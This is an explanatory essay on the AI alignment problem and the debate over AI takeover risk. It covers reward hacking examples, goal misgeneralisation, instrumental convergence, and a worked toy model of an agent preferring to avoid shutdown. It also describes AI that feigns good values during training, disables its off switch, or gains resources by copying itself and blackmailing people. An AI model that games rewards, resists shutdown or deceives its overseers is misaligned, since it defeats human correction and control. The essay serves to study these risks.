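# The AI alignment problem and the case that fears of an AI takeover are overstated

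## What the alignment problem means

The alignment problem is the difficulty of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue what people intend, rather than some other goal that its instructions or training happened to produce. It arises because nobody writes out, line by line, what a modern AI system should do. Engineers choose a measure of success, and a training algorithm adjusts the system until it scores well. The measure and the training examples therefore have to convey everything the engineers meant. The problem affects chatbots, game-playing programs and agents, which are AI systems that take many steps and use tools to complete a task. Some researchers make the takeover argument, that misaligned AI could permanently disempower or kill humanity. Others think that fear is overstated. Some of the disagreement arises because people on both sides use "alignment" and "overstated"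 in several senses.

### Misalignment, malfunction and misuse

An AI system is misaligned when it competently pursues something its makers did not intend. This differs from malfunction and misuse, as a chatbot that handles complaints for an online shop can illustrate. If its link to the orders database drops and it quotes a customer somebody else's refund, it has malfunctioned. If a fraudster gets it to write a convincing message in the shop's name and sends that to customers, the fraudster has misused it. If the shop trains it to close as many complaints as possible and it becomes very good at wearing customers down until they give up, it is misaligned, even though nothing has broken and nobody has given it a malicious instruction.

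Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind make nearly the same distinctions in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sorting severe risks by which party, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, it is the user. In misalignment, the AI system "knowingly" causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system causes harm it did not foresee, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. They add structural risks, which come from the interaction of many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault. These distinctions are useful in practice because ordinary testing works well against mistakes, where nothing is trying to defeat the tests.

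Official documents classify the problem differently. The International AI Safety Report 2026, according to the summary in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, lists possible loss of control under malfunctions, alongside unreliability. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) also treats misalignment as one kind of malfunction and calls the rest "pure malfunction". Still, there is good reason to distinguish misalignment from other malfunctions. Greater competence usually helps with a breakdown, but it makes a misaligned system better at doing the wrong thing.

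Alignment does not solve the problem of misuse either. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that future AI agents with general intelligence would carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse even if aligned, because they would also serve people with terrible goals. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk, though they think techniques that don't are possible in principle. They also hold that misaligned agents would pose catastrophic risks, so their argument does not support neglecting alignment.

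### How a system ends up with the wrong goal

Misalignment can arise from a badly chosen proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, by reinforcement learning (trial and error on a numerical reward). Human players understand that the aim is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the others. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, but the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the racing well enough. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to meet them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored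 20 percent higher, on average, than human players.

Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of a stated objective while defeating its purpose. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) report having collected around 60 cases. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead, which raised its bottom face. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the learning algorithm worked as it should and the task was badly specified. They also note that a strong algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so careful specification matters more as algorithms improve. Replacing a written score with human judges does not solve the problem either. A simulated hand, rewarded by people watching it try to grasp an object,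 learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping it.

Suppose a cleaning robot earns one point for each item it puts in the bin, and ten items lie on the floor. Binning them all earns 10 points. If the robot then tips the bin out and picks everything up again, it earns another 10, and five such rounds earn 50. The room gets no cleaner, but a training algorithm that compares totals will favour the tipping because the score doesn't measure cleanliness. The owner could take away a point for each item that leaves the bin, so that a round of tipping and refilling earns −10 + 10 = 0. But the robot would then also lose 10 points whenever the owner took the rubbish out, so a robot that keeps people away from the bin would score best. The owner could patch that too, but each patch only closes a loophole that somebody has already noticed.

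A system can also learn the wrong goal when the score is right. In goal misgeneralisation, the learned goal matches the intended one in training but departs from it in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The main one uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran capably to the end of the level. Going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin throughout training, and was apparently easier to learn.

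In this case, placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agent far better at going for it. A later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), got an agent to seek the coin by letting it keep learning in the new levels without any information about reward there. Both results are encouraging, but in both cases the experimenters already knew to worry about the coin's position.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) includes an experiment that shows how competently pursuing the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agent did, differs from malfunctioning. An agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it broke down, getting stuck in one spot and doing nothing coherent. They then restored the view and replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in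 a wrong order. The agent steered past every obstacle and followed the bot faithfully, incurring repeated penalties even though it could observe them. By competently pursuing the wrong goal, it scored well below the roughly zero it would have got by doing nothing.

The cleaning robot can fail this way too. Suppose the way it earns points is now flawless, but all the litter in its training houses was paper. It may have learned to bin paper, so in a new home it would leave the banana skin and throw away the post.

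In these small systems, an experimenter can directly compare the intended goal with the learned one. Large models are harder to interpret, but *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* quotes OpenAI as listing reward hacking, a near-synonym for specification gaming, among the causes of a 2026 security incident with its own agents.

### From Wiener to Christian

The worry is much older than these experiments. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), set it out in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in 1960. He began with checkers programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of learning. He took them as evidence that a machine can produce something nobody put into it.

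Wiener warned about machines that follow their instructions literally and act too fast for people to correct them. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learns that it should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learns war from a war game may win on points while the country is destroyed, if the rules of the game do not match what the country wants. Wiener concluded that when a machine acts too fast for people to step in, they need to be certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want. People often quote the part about purpose without the condition about speed, which matters because much of the present dispute is over whether people will be able to step in.

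Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading textbook on AI, restated the problem for modern AI under the name of value alignment. In an essay for the online magazine Edge, he complained that his field had worked hard on maximising whatever objective it was given but had left the choice of objective to others. He wrote that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions." He made the same point mathematically in a 2014 comment, which the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford republished. If a system optimises over *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will often push the remaining *n* − *k* to extreme values, since nothing in the objective constrains them. If people care about one of those neglected variables, the optimum may be dreadful. In Wiener's factory, the objective includes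 daily output but not the stock in the warehouse, so the stock keeps growing.

As a remedy, Russell suggested that machines learn what people want by watching them. A domestic robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning should conclude that the owner values coffee at that hour, but should not start wanting coffee itself. He did not think this would be easy, because people are inconsistent and weak-willed.

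By the end of the decade the term covered much more than runaway optimisers. *The Alignment Problem* (Christian, 2020), a popular book on machine learning, applies it to résumé filters that turn out to have a gender bias, bail and parole algorithms that appear to assess Black and White defendants differently, and possible risks to human existence. Its introduction describes the problem as how to make sure that models capture human norms, understand what people mean and do what people want. Under this broad meaning, someone can hold that the alignment problem is real and pressing in courts and hiring offices and still think the takeover argument is wrong.

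### Aligned with whose intentions?

Whether an AI does "what people intend" depends on which people are meant. If the managers of the online shop are privately glad when customers give up, their chatbot is aligned with the managers and misaligned with the customers. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) builds on this point using economists' principal-agent framework, in which an agent acts on a principal's behalf.

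*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), by Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, is the standard treatment. It separates the technical question of how to get values or principles into a system reliably from the normative question of which ones to put there. Gabriel then lists six things a system might align with, each with some claim to be what alignment means. They can require different actions even for a single user. If a smoker tells a home assistant to order cigarettes, an assistant that follows instructions orders some. One that follows intentions works out the brand and quantity the smoker had in mind. One that follows revealed preferences, those shown in behaviour, keeps ordering cigarettes because the smoker smokes every day. Informed preferences are what the smoker would want if they were rational and knew the facts, which might be to stop. The smoker's objective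 interests probably require a refusal. An assistant that follows values has to decide whether it may overrule an adult about their own health.

Gabriel doubts that engineers can solve the technical part now and "load" the values later, since the method may favour some values over others. Reinforcement learning maximises a total, which suits moral theories that do the same, such as utilitarianism. It suits theories of rights less well, because a right forbids certain acts whatever the total. For whole societies, he proposes looking for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse on reflection, rather than for the one true morality to install. Russell likewise said, in a reply printed in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, that no one he knows in the field wants to put a single universal set of values into a machine.

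Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, grants that a fair process is more plausible than a single correct value system, but objects that this only replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process. His sharper objection is that intentions are not observable, so after any disaster it is easy to say that nobody intended it and to call the system misaligned. For example, if an AI system had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000, it would have been aligned by the intentions and knowledge of the time. If transformers later did great harm, the same system would be judged misaligned in retrospect under a test that looks only at outcomes. Großmann therefore proposes fixing the target in advance. That seems right, and it helps guard against counting every mishap with AI as evidence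 of misalignment.

These open questions only slightly weaken the fear of takeover. People disagree about smoking, rights and justice, but hardly anyone intends to lose control of the future to a machine. Gabriel's "minimalist" alignment, which ties AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, needs far less agreement than the full version.

### What the claim does not require

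The researchers' claim about an AI takeover is less dramatic than the popular picture, in which robots have usually come to hate their makers. The August 2026 profile of Russell in Air Mail's *The View from Here* suggests that Hollywood may have lulled people into treating runaway machine intelligence as science fiction.

The problem can arise without robot bodies, malice or consciousness. In his 2014 comment, Russell had in mind a decision-maker connected to the internet, and through it to billions of screens and most of the world's infrastructure. Neither the bottle factory nor the machine in a thought experiment Russell cites acts out of malice. That machine's only goal is to maximise the number of paper clips, so it sets about converting all the matter it can reach. Russell's concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". Shah, Varma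 and colleagues define a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing that task well, whether or not the system has any inner representation of the goal or "desire" for it.

Some of the researchers' vocabulary can cause this confusion. The DeepMind paper on safety and security describes a misaligned AI as an "adversary" and speaks of "bad intent". In a footnote, the paper takes a very broad view of what it means for a system to know something, which includes even an "instinctive" bias from training. The term "adversary" comes from computer security, where defenders plan for an insider they cannot trust. Researchers use it more to choose safeguards than to explain a machine's psychology.

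The claim that AI could take over requires a highly competent system, a goal that differs from what people intended, some means of acting on the world, and people who cannot correct the system in time. A critic can challenge any of these conditions, but replying that computers have no feelings or that robots are still clumsy doesn't challenge any of them.

### Four things "overstated" can mean

People who call the fear of takeover overstated may be making any of four objections, and evidence about one may be irrelevant to another.

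They may mean that others think takeover too likely. This is a dispute about a probability, say 1 percent against 20.

People who call fears of an AI takeover overstated may mean that others expect it too soon. Someone could accept a 20 percent chance of a takeover and place nearly all of it in the next century. Shah, Irpan and colleagues find it plausible that by 2030 AI will match the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, but a takeover requires more than ability. Russell answers those who see no danger for centuries by recalling that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy less than twenty-four hours before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The anecdote is a fair warning against a confident "never", but it doesn't help predict when a takeover might happen.

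The complaint may instead be about how the harm would happen. Großmann expects much of it to emerge from competition and feedback among many people and AI systems, which could happen even if every single system were aligned. On this view, the familiar takeover story is wrong about the source of the danger, but the danger may be no smaller.

The last complaint is that takeover gets too much attention. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier made it in Edge's *The Myth Of AI*, the 2014 conversation that prompted Russell's comment. Lanier imagines cheap assassination drones that anyone can print at home, sent out by teenagers or terrorists in one scenario and by an AI program in another. Because the drones kill people either way, he sees the problem as the "actuator", the part that touches the physical world, and thinks talk of autonomous algorithms distracts from the hard politics of controlling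 actuators. His argument is strong where dangerous hardware is the scarce ingredient. It is weaker for harm done through software, because there the actuators are the networks and infrastructure that people already depend on and don't want to ban. Whether takeover gets too much attention also depends on how it compares with other problems, so the probability of takeover can't settle the question alone. Someone who puts that probability at 1 percent may still think the world spends too little on preventing it.

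## The case that advanced AI could act against human intent

The takeover argument is about future AI systems that outperform people at nearly everything, including gaining power. People who make it differ in wording and even more in confidence, but most versions rest on six claims:

1. Companies or governments will build highly capable AI agents.
2. Training does not reliably give such agents the goals their makers intended.
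3. Intelligence does not correct a wrong goal.
4. Most goals reward self-preservation and the gathering of resources.
5. A sufficiently capable system could win a conflict with humanity.
6. Humanity might not recover from a first failure.

The reason to expect agents is mostly commercial. An agent does the planning that its owner would have to do with a simpler tool, such as a translation program. Katja Grace describes this incentive in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), as part of the argument she then criticises ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future). Agents were mostly a prediction when she wrote, but companies now sell them. How single-mindedly these agents pursue goals is still an open question.

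An AI system can end up with an unintended goal through a badly chosen proxy, as in the boat race, or through goal misgeneralisation, as with the CoinRun agent. Grace adds that a bad goal can be useful for a while. An AI system whose only objective is to maximise company revenue might make its owner rich until it had enough influence to raise revenue in ways that blatantly harm everyone else. Until then, the owner would have little financial reason to change it.

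### Intelligence and goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and fitting means to ends. A satnav, for example, can find the fastest route to a casino as well as to a hospital. Bostrom therefore rejects the idea that a very intelligent system would notice that its goal was foolish and drop it.

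Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if there are moral facts and anyone who fully understood them would act on them, because a system might plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp those facts. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational in some deep sense, but he could still be a brilliant planner.

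With intelligence defined this narrowly, the thesis is hard to deny, but it only covers which minds are possible, not which ones training will produce. J. Dmitri Gallow suggests in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that a system trained for some task seems more likely to end up wanting to do that task than to want any one of the other things a mind could want. The thesis does show that intelligence doesn't guarantee benevolence, but by itself it gives no reason to expect a bad goal.

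The best-known illustration is the paperclip maximiser, the machine in the thought experiment that Russell cites. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom imagined a well-meaning team building one because of a big mistake in designing a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds people at almost all cognitive tasks. He chose a goal that seems harmless but is worthless when pursued without limit, to show that catastrophe does not require a hostile machine or a wicked programmer. In the 2012 paper, he lists making paperclips alongside counting the grains of sand on Boracay and calculating the digits of pi, and suggests that such simple goals would be easier to build than anything like human values.

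The example assumes a system that maximises one thing. Today's language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing, are not obviously like that. Capping the goal at, say, 32 paperclips might not help, however. Bostrom points out that a maximiser that had made its 32 could still use spare resources to check the count repeatedly, since each check makes success very slightly more certain. This argument works only if using the extra resources has no downside under the system's goals and no other action would serve those goals better. Much of the later dispute is about conditions like these.

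### Why so many goals would favour staying on

The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that many different goals call for the same means. It is the usual answer to Steven Pinker's objection that intelligence brings no drive to dominate, because the thesis does not depend on such a drive.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of this argument in his *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009). He warned that even a chess-playing robot would resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and try to steal resources unless it was designed very carefully. He explained why in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013). The robot chooses whatever leads to the most chess, and it can't play if someone unplugs it, so it acquires the subgoal of preventing that. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, and its goal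 of playing chess gives it no reason not to. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reports that his nine-year-old nephew followed the logic easily, while some adults at his lectures stood up, red in the face, and screamed at him.

Real chess programs don't resist being shut down, because they only search through legal moves, and no legal move can prevent a shutdown. Omohundro's reasoning applies only to a system that represents its own shutdown as a possible event and can act to prevent it. An agent with access to files, email and a cloud-computing account is much closer to meeting those conditions than a chess program is.

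Bostrom generalised the idea, calling a means convergent if having it would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. An agent has reason to keep its present goals because it will stop working towards them if they change. Bostrom thinks this is in a sense more basic than survival for software, which can copy itself and so has little need to preserve any particular copy. He also dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people can have convergent reasons to do something, such as filing tax returns, without feeling an urge to do it.

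Bostrom's exceptions receive less attention than his list of instrumental goals. An agent may have reason to change its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. It may not bother with knowledge it can't use, just as a sea squirt digests part of its own brain once it has settled on a rock. Most importantly, his argument that an AI would gather resources without limit concerns a "singleton", a superintelligence that already has no serious rivals or opposition. The argument is less certain for agents that compete with others of similar power, where he writes that strategic complications may qualify his examples in ways nobody yet fully understands.

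### The power-seeking theorem in miniature

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to replace these intuitions with proof. They work with Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning, in which an agent's actions move it from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing the actions that collect the most reward. They say that optimal policies "tend to" do something if doing it is optimal for most reward functions.

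Consider an agent at a fork. If it lets its operators switch it off, it ends up in one state, Off, for good. If it stays on, it reaches a junction, from which it can settle permanently in A, B or C. Suppose the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, and that nature draws the rewards for Off, A, B and C independently from the same continuous distribution, so that ties have no chance of occurring. By symmetry, each of the four is equally likely to carry the highest reward. Shutdown is best only when Off comes top:

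P(shutdown is best) = 1/4, so P(staying on is best) = 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

Counting gives the same answer. Any four different rewards, say 10, 7, 4 and 1, can be assigned to shutdown and the three outcomes of staying on in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 of them, and in the other 18 the agent does better by staying on. If staying on can lead to *n* outcomes instead of three, the share of assignments that favor it is *n*/(*n* + 1), which reaches 99 percent when *n* is 99. The agent usually avoids shutdown because staying on gives it more possible outcomes, even though no one gave it a fear of death.

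The theorem extends this counting argument to much larger environments. Roughly, it applies when the long-run outcomes available after one action include a copy of those available after another, plus some extra ones. Of all the ways to shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states, at least as many favour the larger set of outcomes as favour the smaller. In Pac-Man, for instance, running into a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, including many that look nothing like the game's real score.

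Turner and colleagues also define power numerically as the average reward an agent could obtain from a state over many possible goals. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can choose between two permanent outcomes has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

The general guarantee, "at least as numerous", is weaker than the three in four of the toy case, and Turner and colleagues leave open whether more symmetries in an environment would make the tendency stronger. The tendency to avoid shutdown also depends on the agent looking beyond the next state. It disappears if the agent cares only about that state, because each action at the fork leads to just one. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to gather resources at other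 agents' expense.

### Trained goals are not random draws

Nobody trains an AI system by choosing its goal at random. If engineers succeed in making shutdown the best outcome nine times out of ten when an operator asks for it, then staying on is best at most one time in ten, however many outcomes it leaves open. Turner and colleagues themselves caution that counting every shuffle of rewards among outcomes equally ignores that some are more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward.

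They also acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), partly addresses this limitation with a theorem that extends power-seeking results to agents within a small margin, ε, of the optimum. But Turner has since become more sceptical about what such results imply for real systems. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that reward shapes a system during training, but that the finished system need not pursue it. If so, a theorem about agents that maximise a reward function may describe trained systems poorly, whatever the reward function is.

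The best reply is that the argument doesn't depend on random goals. Omohundro's robot has the goal its designer chose. An article in Scientific American makes the same point with a robot whose sole instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has an incentive to disable its own off switch. Random goals let mathematicians prove results without knowing a system's actual goal, but the coffee robot has this incentive without them. This reply seems right for a system whose instruction really is its sole goal, but whether training produces such systems has to be tested by experiment.

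Gallow instead grants the random draws for the sake of argument and asks how much follows from them. He first argues that Bostrom's definition conflates two claims, that power or resources would be useful to have and that it would be rational to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help most people with most of their aims, but trying to become one is sensible for few of them, given the time it takes and the chance of failure. A superintelligent agent that wants only to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and accumulate technology on the way.

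In the toy case, suppose that the four rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that resisting shutdown reduces the agent's reward by *c*. Staying on is then best only if the highest of A, B and C exceeds Off by more than *c*, which happens with probability (1 − *c*) − (1 − *c*⁴)/4. This probability is the familiar 75 percent when *c* is 0, about 45 percent when *c* is 0.3, and about 27 percent when *c* is 0.5, so a moderate penalty is enough to make the agent accept shutdown in most cases.

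Some people told Gallow that a superintelligence would find such costs trivial. He answers that a cost is whatever an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the costs low is assuming something about what the superintelligence wants. His answer is only partly convincing, because the chance of failure is also a cost, and it plausibly falls as capability rises, whatever the agent wants.

Gallow then uses decision theory to look for tendencies that would hold under random desires. In a one-off choice between two acts, he finds none: the desires are as likely to favour either. With more options, or with a series of choices, he finds three biases:

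- Agents lean towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with many possible results gets a value averaged over all of them, which pulls it towards the middle, so it seldom comes out best.
- They often lean towards keeping their present desires. Suppose an agent will later choose between *a* and *b*, and could first adopt new desires that would make it pick *a*. Changing leads to one outcome and not changing leads to the better of two, so with identical draws, keeping its desires is best two times in three.
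- They lean towards acts that allow more choices later, which is the bias at work in the toy case.

Gallow argues that none of the three biases amounts to a bias towards survival or resources. In one example, an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it lives. Roulette opens up more later choices, so an agent with randomly chosen desires will usually prefer to pull the trigger. Gallow adds that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. He concludes that the biases at best weakly support the idea that catastrophe is the default outcome.

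Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow's results weaken the claim that almost any mind would seek power. They do much less to weaken the narrower claim that agents companies train to finish long, difficult tasks will often find that shutdown gets in the way. That claim depends on the tasks and the training, and Gallow himself ends by calling for empirical work on what desires AI systems are likely to have.

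### Winning, and not getting a second try

An agent with a motive to resist people still needs the means. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski doubts that intelligence alone would provide them. Einstein could get a cat into a carrier, but he would use physical strength, not genius. When the Australian military tried to massacre emus in the 1930s, the emus outmanoeuvred it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, answered these one by one. On the cat, MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* argues that a system needs only an internet connection to trade shares, rent computers, copy its own code and hire people to do physical work, and that people are easier than cats to persuade, pay or blackmail. On the emus, it argues that repeated encounters favour the side that learns. Humans went from fighting rats with clubs and cats to using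 traps, poison and birth control.

Grace's better objection is that human power comes from what societies have accumulated and how well their members coordinate, rather than from individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day for a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the oceans. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with someone as clever as John von Neumann working on it. Grace also points out that AI systems are not allowed to own property, vote or keep the money their work earns. We should therefore not expect a system somewhat smarter than any person to outdo a civilisation.

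But an AI system need not be alone. MIRI suggests thinking of a server farm as whole villages of Einsteins, where anything one learns can pass quickly to the rest and adding another means copying a file. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing knowledge and at coordinating. The remaining disagreement is mostly about quantity. She thinks AI systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, and that systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. It is plausible that AI could win if enough AI labour were working towards the wrong ends, but the argument does not establish how soon that much labour will exist, or how much of it would pursue the AI systems' own goals.

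The claim about recovery gives the argument its urgency. People usually make new technology safe by fixing what goes wrong, and in *ASI existential risk* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Nielsen (2025) regards this as the sceptics' best reply. The world responded to the ozone hole with the Montreal Protocol, and for every invention like leaded petrol or asbestos, there are thousands whose early problems were largely overcome by existing institutions. Nielsen expects the method to keep working in the short term, but he thinks it depends on capabilities improving slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

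A takeover could defeat this method because it would disempower the people who do the fixing. Warning signs might also be missing. Bostrom describes a system that behaves well while cooperation is the best way to get what it wants, then finds itself in a situation where destroying humanity would serve its goal better. Its earlier good behavior would have depended on its circumstances, so it would be poor evidence of how the system would act in the new situation. But if badly aligned systems fail early, clumsily and often, people will have plenty to learn from before everything is at stake.

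### "If anyone builds it"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, defend the most confident version of the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect every human to die if any group builds a superintelligence using methods and knowledge like today's.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the claim that developers grow modern AI systems rather than design them. Engineers run the training, but they do not choose the billions of numbers it produces inside a model and for the most part can't read them, so they can't write in a goal directly or reliably check which goal the model has. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. Humans ended up with a taste for sweetness and then invented sweeteners with no calories, which few people would have predicted from the selection pressure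 alone. By analogy, training an AI system to be helpful might leave it with preferences that went along with helpfulness during training, but that a superintelligence could satisfy better in a world without people.

They add that engineers can only practise on systems too weak to kill everyone, but their methods have to work on the first system that is strong enough. They don't claim to know how humanity would lose, just as an amateur playing a chess engine can't predict which move will beat them. They call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

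The point about growing is largely correct and supports serious uncertainty about what a trained system will pursue, but it does not by itself support near-certainty that the result will be lethal. Grace questions that step by responding to an older argument of Yudkowsky's, that human value is "fragile" because leaving out a single ingredient, such as boredom, could ruin the future. She says a human face is fragile in the same sense, since it looks badly wrong without a nose, yet image generators trained on many faces hardly ever leave the nose out. Omitting it is the sort of mistake people make when they draw from memory. A system that learned human values as well as existing systems learn faces might come close enough.

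The comparison has a limit, which Grace partly concedes. Anyone can see a missing nose, but a system that understood it was in training might act as though it had the intended values while holding others. Its real goals could then be arbitrarily far from the intended ones.

Others hold a milder view, accepting much of this but considering catastrophe possible and preventable. Google DeepMind, for example, treats misalignment as a severe risk to plan for and sets out ways to reduce it in its paper on technical safety. In 2012, Bostrom thought deliberate effort might produce a superintelligence that valued human welfare. Grace calls existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but doesn't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. Even MIRI, replying to Cegłowski years before the book, said a sensible plan should avoid any need to get everything right on the first try. It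 recommended giving advanced systems limited tasks instead of open-ended goals, making them accept correction and keeping their side effects small.

People on both sides of the takeover debate can agree that training sometimes gives an AI the wrong goal. They disagree about whether the errors will be small enough to survive and visible enough to correct. Those who expect fatal errors that no one notices in time will want to stop building advanced AI, while those who expect warning will want better tests and safeguards, and perhaps slower development.

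### The weakest link

Grace's post lists sixteen gaps in the argument. Two concern whether AI systems will be goal-directed, four whether their goals will be bad, and nine whether they could overpower humanity. The last is an objection to the argument as a whole. She does not rank them. By count, the claim that AI could overpower humanity looks weakest, but the fact that software is easy to copy answers a good part of those nine.

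The claim about self-preservation and resources is more likely the weakest when used to support a takeover. It is easy to show that power would help with most goals, but the takeover argument needs systems that would seek enough power to disempower humanity. Several of the gaps Grace identifies are in the step from the first claim to the second.

The reasoning about chess robots and paperclips describes a perfectly consistent agent, a utility maximiser that always does whatever scores best by a single measure. No physical system can fully be one, because the computation is intractable. Grace imagines AI systems that behave more like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. They plan and forecast, but they don't build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because their makers didn't build in that kind of behaviour. Some theorists expect such systems to become more consistent over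 time, since inconsistency is wasteful. Grace replies with the example of an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it tries to fix this by valuing oranges the same as pears, its preferences are still circular.

Another gap concerns time horizons. Taking over the world would help an AI, if at all, only with goals that extend far enough into the future. Similarly, someone who cares most about winning their current timed chess game has no reason to spend the afternoon raising money for better chess equipment.

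The argument also depends on how hard it would be for AI systems to take over. Grace remarks that ruling the universe would, all else equal, help her romantic life, but that it is not a sensible way to go about it. AI systems might find conquest easier than she would, but the argument requires it to be so much easier that an absurd plan becomes the best one available. This is an empirical claim that its proponents have mostly not tried to measure.

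In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) answer each of Grace's objections by arguing that existing work already addresses it or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids it. They think current alignment techniques are probably insufficient to prevent a catastrophe. Commercial pressure also adds to the danger. MIRI notes that companies profit from systems that solve a wider variety of problems more reliably, and that "maximization is easier to specify than laziness". Grace also sees pressure toward safer systems, because customers don't want an agent that does shocking things to carry out their instructions. She admits that this pressure will be weaker than it should be, since some of the harm would fall on people other than customers.

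Grace objects to the argument as a whole by applying it to corporations instead of AI. Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's, seek power and can do things no individual can. They cause real problems, but few people expect them to end the world. A defender can reply that corporations consist of people, who can refuse to go along, and that corporations are neither very coherent nor vastly more intelligent than everyone else. Grace answers that the argument must then state those differences and show that they hold for AI. The reliance on people is the easiest difference to defend, because a company needs human employees to carry out a monstrous plan, and a company of AI agents might not.

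## The objection that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate

Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, thinks the takeover argument mistakenly treats the desire for power as part of intelligence. In his view, the two often occur together in humans because natural selection gave people a desire for power and status along with their brains. A machine has only the goals that something has put into it, so being much more intelligent than humans would not by itself make it want power.

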